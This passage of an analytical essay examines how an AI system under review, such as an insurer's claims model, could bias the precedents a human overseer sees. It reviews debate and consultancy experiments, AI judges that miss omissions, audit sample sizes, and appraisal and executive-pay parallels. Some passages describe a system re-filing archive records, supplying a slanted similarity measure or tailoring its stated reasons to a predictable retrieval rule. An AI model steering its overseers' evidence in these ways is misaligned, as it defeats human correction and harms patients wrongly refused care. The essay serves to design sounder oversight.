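Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer assigned by the researchers that is wrong half the time. This is the closest existing test of one interested party choosing the evidence, because the consultant knows the whole story, wants the judge to pick the assigned answer even when it is wrong, and decides which quotations the judge sees.

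This test doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the consultant can also make false statements between the quotations, and the judge can ask questions. Judges also have good reason to distrust a consultant who is wrong half the time. A nurse who believes the insurer's system is nearly always right would probably be less careful.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with language models as the advisers. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in each experiment.

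| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 76% |

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistakes judges made with a consultant, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges did better with two debaters, even though the debaters together revealed less of the story on average (3.5%) than a consultant did (5.8%).

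GPT-4 is the exception in the table because it was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. An opponent adds little when judges can already easily tell that the first adviser is defending a wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues tested how advisers' persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy by having models write several versions of each argument and using another model to pick the most persuasive. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. This is probably the best evidence for debate, since it suggests that an opponent becomes more useful as the system under review gets better at persuading people.

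These experiments succeeded where Parrish's failed. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues credit their longer debates, judges' inability to read the story, and judges' freedom to ask questions. The questions may not have mattered much, because Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy in debates with and without them. If the main reason was that judges couldn't read the story, an opponent would help most where the overseer can't inspect the evidence, and a nurse who could easily search all 400 old claims would gain less.

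### Judges who already have a view

The judges in these experiments had no opinion about the stories beforehand, but a nurse who sees a refusal before she reads the claim may already be inclined to agree with the refusal. Confirmation bias may then lead her to favour evidence that supports it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with strong views about Covid-19, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom were sceptical of it. They judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of those judges still had the right answer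 at the end.

Most AI systems in use are right much more often than these consultants, so it is harder for an opponent to help people do better than they would by trusting the system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on three of every four questions, which covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Everyone could question the system, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

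People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 69% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the system's answer. On questions the system got wrong, though, people who read both arguments were more accurate. An insurer would want an opponent to have this effect, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison, and each person saw only one question that the system got wrong.

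In their second experiment, 106 people read the AI's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. Some also received a list of research questions that the same AI had written to help them check its work. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. Letting the nurse search the archive herself would remove the system's control over the examples, but she might still look mainly for claims that fitted the refusal.

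An opponent can also talk an overseer out of a correct decision. Recchia and colleagues didn't find this in their experiment, but they cite work by Kenton and colleagues in which hearing an opponent made AI judges more accurate when the system was wrong and less accurate when it was right. If most of an insurer's refusals are sound, even a small loss of accuracy on those could cancel out the gain on the unsound ones.

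### Results with newer models

The most recent experiments give debate some support, but the benefit depends heavily on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

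The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The nine-point gap between the groups at the end could also be due to chance, since each had fewer than a hundred people. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall wasn't statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers to coding and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, so neither model had to argue for a position it had assessed as wrong. In three of the five model pairings, adding the critic lowered the judges' approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no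 difference.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once there was a critic. Before relying on an opponent, an insurer could test for both problems by measuring whether the opponent spots more bad refusals than the nurses do, and whether the nurses still read the file after hearing from it. The opponent might need only one critique, since Elasky and colleagues found that the first gave almost all the benefit and further rounds added nothing measurable.

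Wording can influence the verdict even when both sides have the same evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories in which both debaters knew all the facts and couldn't invent any. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated early impressions. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style may matter less.

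### What the opponent needs

An opponent can only show cases it has access to. Suppose five of the insurer's 400 old claims would reveal that the refusal was wrong, but the opponent can search only 40 claims drawn at random. It would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the first system chose the 40 claims, it could leave out all five. The nurse would then see a debate that looked fair, which might reassure her more than the three refusals alone.

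The opponent also has to recognise which examples are revealing. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the honest side had failed to present important evidence, even though most of the debaters were experienced and all had the full story. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of mistakes in their debates was a weak argument from the honest side, usually because it chose poor quotations. An archive of thousands of claims would be harder to search than one short story.

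The opponent may overlook the same things as the first system, especially if one is a copy of the other. Suppose the opponent finds the telling claim in 80% of all cases, but in only 30% of the cases the first system got wrong, because both miss a certain kind of note in the medical file. The 80% figure would make the opponent look like a strong safeguard, but patients' protection depends on the 30% figure.

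Copies can still be useful. Khan and colleagues often had copies of the same model argue against each other, and judges did well. But the researchers told one copy to defend the right answer, and a copy left to form its own view might agree with the refusal. Elasky and colleagues' critics did form their own view, and they were the same model as the system they were checking, so a copy can catch some of the mistakes that its own model makes.

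Carro and colleagues found a related problem when AI judges discussed a debate before deciding. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Although these results are for judges rather than opponents, they are a reason to build the opponent from a different model if a good enough one is available.

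The opponent's interests matter as much as its abilities. If the insurer trained both systems to keep costs down, the opponent would gain nothing by showing the nurse a paid claim. If the insurer instead rewarded it for every refusal she overturned, the opponent would look for misleading paid claims even when the refusal was right. Irving and colleagues let both players argue for the same answer, so that neither is forced to lie. For an insurer, that would mean rewarding the opponent for agreeing with sound refusals as well as for exposing bad ones, which requires some way of finding out later which refusals were sound.

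## What would independent selection of examples require?

An opponent can correct a one-sided selection only if it can search the archive and find the cases that matter. The alternative is to let neither side choose. Moving the retrieval code to another department wouldn't achieve this on its own, because a system can also influence the examples through the pool of cases, the timing of the choice, the measure of similarity, the recorded outcomes, and the overseer's ignorance of what is missing.

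### A complete pool that the system cannot edit

If the judged system can delete, reword or re-file past cases, it can skew the examples that even a fair selection rule returns. The insurer's archive holds 400 knee claims, of which it paid 310. Suppose the system moves 250 of the paid claims into a category called "general rehabilitation". That leaves 60 paid and 90 refused, so three knee claims drawn at random will all be refusals about 21% of the time instead of 1%. An auditor who checked only the draw would not detect the change.

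Small changes to individual records can have a similar effect. House appraisers usually value a home by comparing it with similar homes that sold recently. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, 2024) studied 4.6 million loan applications and found that some appraisers under-reported the features of the comparison homes to inflate their valuations. If an appraiser records a three-bathroom house as having two, its buyer seems to have paid the same price for less, so the home under review looks more valuable.

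An insurer could keep the original records where the system can read them but not change them, and add corrections beside the old entries instead of overwriting them. To check that the pool is complete, the insurer could compare the number of claims in it with the number of payments and refusal letters sent, using records the system doesn't maintain.

### A selection rule that comes before the decision

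If somebody fixes the retrieval rule beforehand and runs the code without giving it the model's decision, the code can't limit its search to cases that match that decision. The same precaution makes sense when people pick the examples, because they choose differently once they know which answer the examples should support.

*Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, by Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, examined homes that two appraisers had valued within six months of each other. Only one of the two knew the contract price, the price the buyer and seller had agreed on. Appraisers who knew this price differed in how they selected, adjusted and weighted comparable sales. They were more than twice as likely to value the home at or above the contract price, and their valuations were 4.2% to 8.3% higher on average.

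Some of that difference may be reasonable, because an agreed price is evidence of what a home is worth. But the lender already knows the price and wants the appraisal to check it, and an appraisal that starts from the price is a much weaker check. Similarly, if a search for precedents starts from the refusal, the nurse learns little from the precedents that she hadn't already learned from the refusal.

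The rule has to cover how cases are presented as well as which ones appear. *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2019) traced most of the bias to the weight that appraisers gave each comparable sale after choosing it. Unequal weighting put an additional 23% of valuations at or above the contract price. The rule for the nurse's screen should therefore also set the order of the claims and specify which facts the screen highlights.

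Scientists can commit themselves in advance through preregistration, in which they publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting any data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes extending this to experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, where running another version of a test takes seconds and costs pennies. To show the danger of selective reporting, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to no effect to the reverse effect. A researcher could report only three models that agreed and present the finding as robust.

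Vaccaro's template calls for the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the settings and the rules for discarding answers. If the system retrieves documents, the template also calls for details of which collection the system searches and how it filters and ranks the results. An insurer could use much the same list for the nurse's screen.

The template also includes a question about how many versions the researcher tried first. Suppose each possible selection rule has a 5% chance of making a system look better than it is. A developer who tries 59 unrelated rules has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does this, and can register that rule before the first real claim arrives. A registered rule is therefore much more reassuring if the developer must also disclose the rules they discarded.

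Vaccaro hasn't tested whether preregistration would change what researchers report about AI agents. In research on people, preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if preregistration curbs selective reporting. But researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

If the rule includes a random draw, the draw should happen after the system has committed to a decision and its reasons. A system that knew the rule could often predict which refused claim would be picked as most similar and word its reasons to match, but it couldn't do this with a claim that nobody had drawn yet.

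### A similarity measure from someone else

A rule such as "show the most similar claim" leaves the choice of example largely open until somebody defines "similar". Suppose the new patient is 45 and can bend the knee to 70 degrees. The insurer refused a past claim from a 46-year-old who could bend the knee to 120 degrees, and paid one from a 63-year-old who could bend it to 72 degrees. A measure that gives most weight to age will select the refused claim, and one that gives most weight to movement will select the paid claim. If the system being judged supplies the measure, it can steer toward a refusal by giving most weight to age, without breaking the rule.

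Measures trained on human judgements of similarity can return more useful examples, as in the butterfly experiment, but someone other than the system's developer would need to collect those judgements.

The system could also influence the search through its description of the new case. If it writes the summary used in the search and leaves out how stiff the knee is, an independent measure will return claims from patients who were recovering well. The search should start from the claim form and the medical file instead of the system's summary.

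### Outcomes that somebody has checked

An archive records what the insurer decided, which may differ from what it should have decided. If nobody checks those decisions, old mistakes become support for new ones. Suppose 30 of the 90 knee refusals were wrong, and six of those patients appealed and won. The archive would mark six refusals as overturned, and the other 24 wrong ones would look no different from the 60 correct ones. Three refusals drawn at random from the 84 that still stand would include at least one wrong refusal about 64% of the time.

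Successful appeals are useful evidence, but they are a selected sample too. Patients who appeal may have more time, more money or a more helpful doctor than those who give up. To estimate how many refusals were wrong, the insurer would need a clinician to review a random sample without seeing the original decisions. The display could then show whether anyone had checked each precedent and what they found.

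### A record of the missing cases

The overseer also needs to know how many cases the pool holds, how they turned out, and which close matches the rule left out. Otherwise, the nurse can't tell whether three refusals are all the cases there were or a small part of a pool with very different outcomes. Publishing the sample alone isn't enough, because a hand-picked sample can look representative. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2020) found this kind of selection difficult to detect.

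A person may use such a record after a simple prompt, since a one-line hint about the hidden numbers greatly reduced neglect in Enke's experiment. AI overseers seem to need more help. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes drafted by AI "scribes" from conversations between doctors and patients. Published audits had found that omissions were the most common error in such notes.

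Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. The flawed note either lacked a fact that the conversation had established or contained an added or altered fact. The researchers then measured how often an AI judge with the transcript scored the flawed note below the sound one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing ones.

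Rewording the instructions, combining several votes and automatically optimising the prompt changed how readily the judges flagged a problem, but didn't make them usefully better at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues think that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point to.

Turning the question into a checklist helped. The judge first listed the facts that the transcript established, then looked for each one in the note. A version that did this in separate steps detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. A version that used a single prompt detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, and both failed when the missing fact reappeared elsewhere in the note.

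Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

The study was about facts missing from a note, but a checklist should also help with cases missing from a display. An AI overseer asked whether any relevant claim is missing would probably do little better than guess. It could more easily check whether the display included the closest paid claim if it had that claim's number. The list of expected claims would have to come from the pool, as Fox and colleagues drew their facts from the transcript rather than the note under review.

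### How many random cases an audit needs

For checking a system as a whole, the simplest independent rule is a random draw. Suppose a share *p* of the system's decisions are wrong and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being right, so the probability that all of them are right is (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

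| Random cases checked | Chance of catching a failure if 5% are wrong | Chance of catching a failure if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 299 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

If 5% of decisions are failures, three random cases would include none of them about six times out of seven. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of catching at least one failure needs about 3/p random cases, where p is the failure rate. That number hardly depends on the size of a large archive, so at a 5% failure rate, 59 cases work about as well for 400,000 decisions as for 4,000.

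A lot of harm can also go undetected when a review finds no mistakes. If an insurer refuses 100,000 claims a year and a reviewer checks 59 of those refusals and finds no mistakes, nearly 5,000 refusals could still be wrong.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. An AI judge that caught 36.9% of them, like the better checklist in the clinical notes, would detect failures in only 1.8% of cases if the true rate were 5%. The required sample would then rise from 59 cases to about 160. In that sample, the judge would catch about three of the eight bad decisions and, with the same false-alarm rate as that checklist, also flag about nine good ones.

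Random checks are inefficient when failures are concentrated in one type of case. Suppose knee claims make up 2% of all refusals, half of the knee refusals are wrong, and every other refusal is right. The overall failure rate is 1%, so an auditor who checked 59 random refusals would have only a 45% chance of finding a failure. Checking five random knee refusals would give a 97% chance. An auditor can get this benefit through stratified sampling, dividing the cases into groups and drawing at random from each.

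### Relevance against independence

Random cases are good for auditing a system but often useless for judging a single decision. Suppose the insurer's full archive holds 40,000 claims, including the 400 for physiotherapy after knee surgery. A random sample of three claims would include at least one of those 400 only 3% of the time, so the nurse would usually be comparing a stiff knee with unrelated cases, such as dental work or hearing aids.

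Stratified sampling helps here too. If the software draws three claims at random from the 400, all three will be relevant, and there is about a 99% chance that at least one was paid. But some of the patients may have been recovering much faster than this one. The insurer could narrow the group to patients whose knees still didn't bend past 90 degrees after 20 sessions. If only four claims fit that description, a draw of three leaves out only one, so whoever wrote the description has effectively chosen the examples.

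A fixed retrieval rule could instead show the closest paid claim and the closest refused one. Both would be relevant, but the choice would depend entirely on the similarity measure. In the butterfly experiment, people were less accurate with this kind of rule than with random examples when the measure came from an ordinary classifier. Showing one claim of each kind also hides that the insurer pays more than three quarters of claims.

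A display could combine these approaches by showing the closest claim with each outcome, two random claims from the same group, and the group's totals. If the random claims looked more like the new claim than the closest ones did, the nurse would have reason to question the measure. Nobody seems to have tested such a display on reviewers, and it would take longer to read.

### Executive pay and the limits of disclosure

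When companies set a chief executive's pay, they commonly compare it with pay at "peer" companies. This is a close human parallel to choosing true examples, because the peers and their pay figures are real. *Peer Choice in CEO Compensation* (Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi, 2012) reports that a committee of the board usually suggests the peers, often with a consultant's guidance, and that executives typically review the list. The chief executive can therefore influence the comparison.

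The New York Stock Exchange is an extreme case. Its chairman, Richard Grasso, received a pay package worth $187 million. Faulkender and Yang (2010) note in *Inside the black box* that the exchange's peer group included financial institutions many times its size but no other stock exchange.

Faulkender and Yang examined the peer groups of 657 large and mid-sized US companies. They matched each chosen peer with an unchosen company that seemed about equally likely to be chosen, based on features such as industry and size. At the median company, the chosen peers paid their chief executives $470,480, or 10.7%, more than the matched companies did. The average gap was $1.19 million. The bias was far from universal, since the typical chosen peer paid more than its match at 55% of companies and less at 35%.

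A chief executive's pay was also about 0.58% higher for each 1% increase in median pay among the chosen peers, after allowing for company size, performance and pay at similar companies in the same industry. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the peer group caused the higher pay.

Small groups had more bias, with a median gap of 18.9% in groups of up to 16 peers and 5.7% in larger ones. Faulkender and Yang suggest that companies find it harder to justify a long list of highly paid peers.

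Albuquerque and colleagues also found that companies chose better-paid peers, by an average of 13.3% with Faulkender and Yang's method and 3.7% with another team's. But they think most of the effect is a reward for talent. A company with an unusually able chief executive might reasonably compare itself with others that pay for ability, even if the usual measures of similarity don't include ability.

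To test this, they separated the part of the gap predicted by signs of talent, such as past performance and press coverage, from the part predicted by weak oversight. The talent part had two to almost ten times as much effect on pay. In one comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in the talent part was associated with up to $1,811,000 more pay, compared with $184,000 for the weak-oversight part.

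These figures depend on how well the signs capture what they stand for. Press coverage may reflect fame as much as ability, and a company with a strong board might still choose flattering peers. The two teams' findings on later performance also differ. Albuquerque and colleagues found that the talent part of the gap predicted better results, while Faulkender and Yang (2012), in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?*, found that companies with more biased peer groups did not later earn higher returns. Economists with thousands of peer lists can't agree on whether companies chose their peers fairly, so a nurse with three claims has little hope of telling whether those claims were chosen fairly.

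In their second paper, Faulkender and Yang also tested whether disclosure helps. A US rule that took effect in December 2006 made companies name their peers. Most had chosen their 2006 peer groups before they knew about the final rule, so that year serves as a baseline. By 2009, the average pay gap between chosen peers and matched companies had risen from $1.285 million to $1.553 million. Companies had added higher-paying peers and dropped lower-paying ones.

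The increase was less clear when Faulkender and Yang counted each company once, using its median peer. The average gap then barely changed, although the median gap still rose. The rule also covered all these companies at once and coincided with a financial crisis, so the study shows that disclosure failed to remove the bias, but not that it made the bias worse. Companies with high institutional ownership didn't become more biased, perhaps because large investors were willing and able to object. Publishing an insurer's selection rule could similarly have no effect if nobody with power over the insurer read it.

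Disclosure may also have had a side effect. Ormazabal, Jochem and Rajamani found that it contributed to a rise in companies naming one another as peers, which reduced the risks their managers took.

Biased choices can also contaminate the pool. DiPrete (2019) describes how an overpaid chief executive becomes a peer for other companies and raises pay there too. Similarly, a wrongly confirmed refusal in the insurer's archive could become a precedent for the next one.

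### Home appraisals before and after 2009

The Home Valuation Code of Conduct, a reform of US home appraisals that took effect in May 2009, went further than disclosure by limiting who could influence the appraiser, who chooses the comparable sales. Buyers, sellers, estate agents and lenders who planned to sell the loan all wanted appraisals to reach the contract price. Washington Mutual, a large lender, allegedly pressed an appraisal company to use only appraisers on an approved list. The code was part of an agreement between New York's attorney general, the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and their regulator.

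The code banned lenders and other interested parties from influencing appraisals. It also required lenders to separate the staff who made loans from those who handled appraisals, and allowed only the lender or its authorised agent to select the appraiser. The code lasted little more than a year, but Congress put similar independence rules into federal law (Alston & Bird, 2022).

Ding and Nakamura (2015), in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct on Appraisal*, compared homes whose loans the code covered with more expensive homes, whose loans it often didn't cover. Before the code, 11% of appraisals in the covered group came in below the contract price. In the six months after it took effect, that share rose by 2.1 percentage points more than in the comparison group. The share of appraisals at least 5% above the contract price fell by an extra 1.2 points, though this result was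 less certain. The code's real effects may have been larger, since it also covered many loans in the comparison group.

The reform had drawbacks. Before the code, lenders refused 3.2% of applications for covered loans on the grounds that the home wasn't worth enough. That share then fell by only 0.5 percentage points, while the share for uncovered loans fell by 1.5. After allowing for other differences between the loans, Ding and Nakamura estimate that the share for covered loans was 1.2 points higher than it would have been without the code. They think that tighter lending may have deepened the fall in house prices. They also point out that a low appraisal isn't necessarily more accurate.

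Many lenders also began to order appraisals through management companies, which reduced direct contact between the lender and the appraiser. In Ding and Nakamura's data, these companies' share of appraisals grew from about 4.5% in the second quarter of 2009 to 47.6% by the end of 2011. Critics worried that the companies paid appraisers less and sent some to areas they didn't know. An insurer that hired an outside firm to choose examples could have the same problem if the firm knew little about physiotherapy.

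The code seems to have reduced inflated valuations for refinancing, where a homeowner replaces one loan with another and there is no sale price. Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao (2019), in *Can Regulation De-bias Appraisers?*, put the reduction at 16% among large lenders. The evidence conflicts on whether the loans became safer. Agarwal and colleagues found that the code increased defaults, while Shi and Zhang (2015), in *Appraisal inflation*, found lower default rates among covered refinance loans than among uncovered ones.

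The code left one large gap, because appraisers valuing a home for a purchase could still know the contract price when they chose comparable sales. *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020) cites evidence that over 90% of purchase appraisals between 2013 and 2017 were still at or above the contract price.

When a home is refinanced, the owner or loan officer estimates its value on the application, but the rules forbid anyone to tell the appraiser the estimate. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little found that about 7% of refinance appraisals matched the estimate exactly. In Ding and Nakamura's covered group, about 36% of purchase appraisals matched the contract price exactly, even after the code. The comparison is rough, because a price that a buyer has agreed to pay is better evidence of value than an owner's estimate, but it suggests that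 concealing the desired answer matters at least as much as separating departments. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little concluded that coincidence couldn't explain the 7%, so the concealment was imperfect.

### The refused claim with independent examples

To apply these requirements to the physiotherapy claim, the insurer could give the archive and the retrieval code to a team that doesn't report to the claims system's developers. Before the claim arrived, the team would set a rule to show the closest paid claim, the closest refused claim and two random knee claims. Clinicians would choose the facts used to judge how close two claims are, such as how far the knee bends and how many sessions the patient has had. The software would take those facts from the medical file and run the search without access to the refusal.

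The nurse would read the file and record her own view before she saw any examples or the system's decision, because examples can change how people read a case. The screen might then show a paid claim from a patient whose knee bent to 75 degrees, a refused claim from a patient with a similar knee whose paperwork came a year late, and two random claims, both paid. Below them, it would show the totals of 310 paid and 90 refused, how many of the refusals a clinician had checked, and how many of those were wrong. It would also link to the next closest claims in the archive.

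She could still confirm the refusal, and she might be right to, for example if the patient has recovered enough to exercise at home. But she would have to find such a reason in the file, because the past claims would no longer seem to show that the insurer normally refuses such requests.

The insurer would also need to measure whether independent examples lead nurses to overturn sound refusals along with bad ones. This could happen, since the appraisal reform seems to have led lenders to refuse some loans that they would otherwise have made. A trial could give some nurses the old screen and others the new one, using claims that a panel of clinicians had already judged, and count how often each group overturned sound refusals and upheld bad ones.

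A separate audit would look for failures that no single screen could reveal. Every few months, the team could draw 299 refusals at random, after the system had decided them, and give them to clinicians who hadn't seen the decisions. At 15 minutes a file, the review would take about 75 hours. If 1% of refusals were wrong, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. The team could add a few refusals from each type of treatment in case the mistakes were concentrated in one type. It could also put the clinicians' verdicts into the archive as checked outcomes.

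If an AI system did the nurse's job, the insurer should also test it without showing it any past claims. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, correctly labelled precedents made the largest Claude and GPT models agree less often with human judgement, even though no interested party had picked the precedents. A reviewer like that might do best when shown only the policy and the patient's file.
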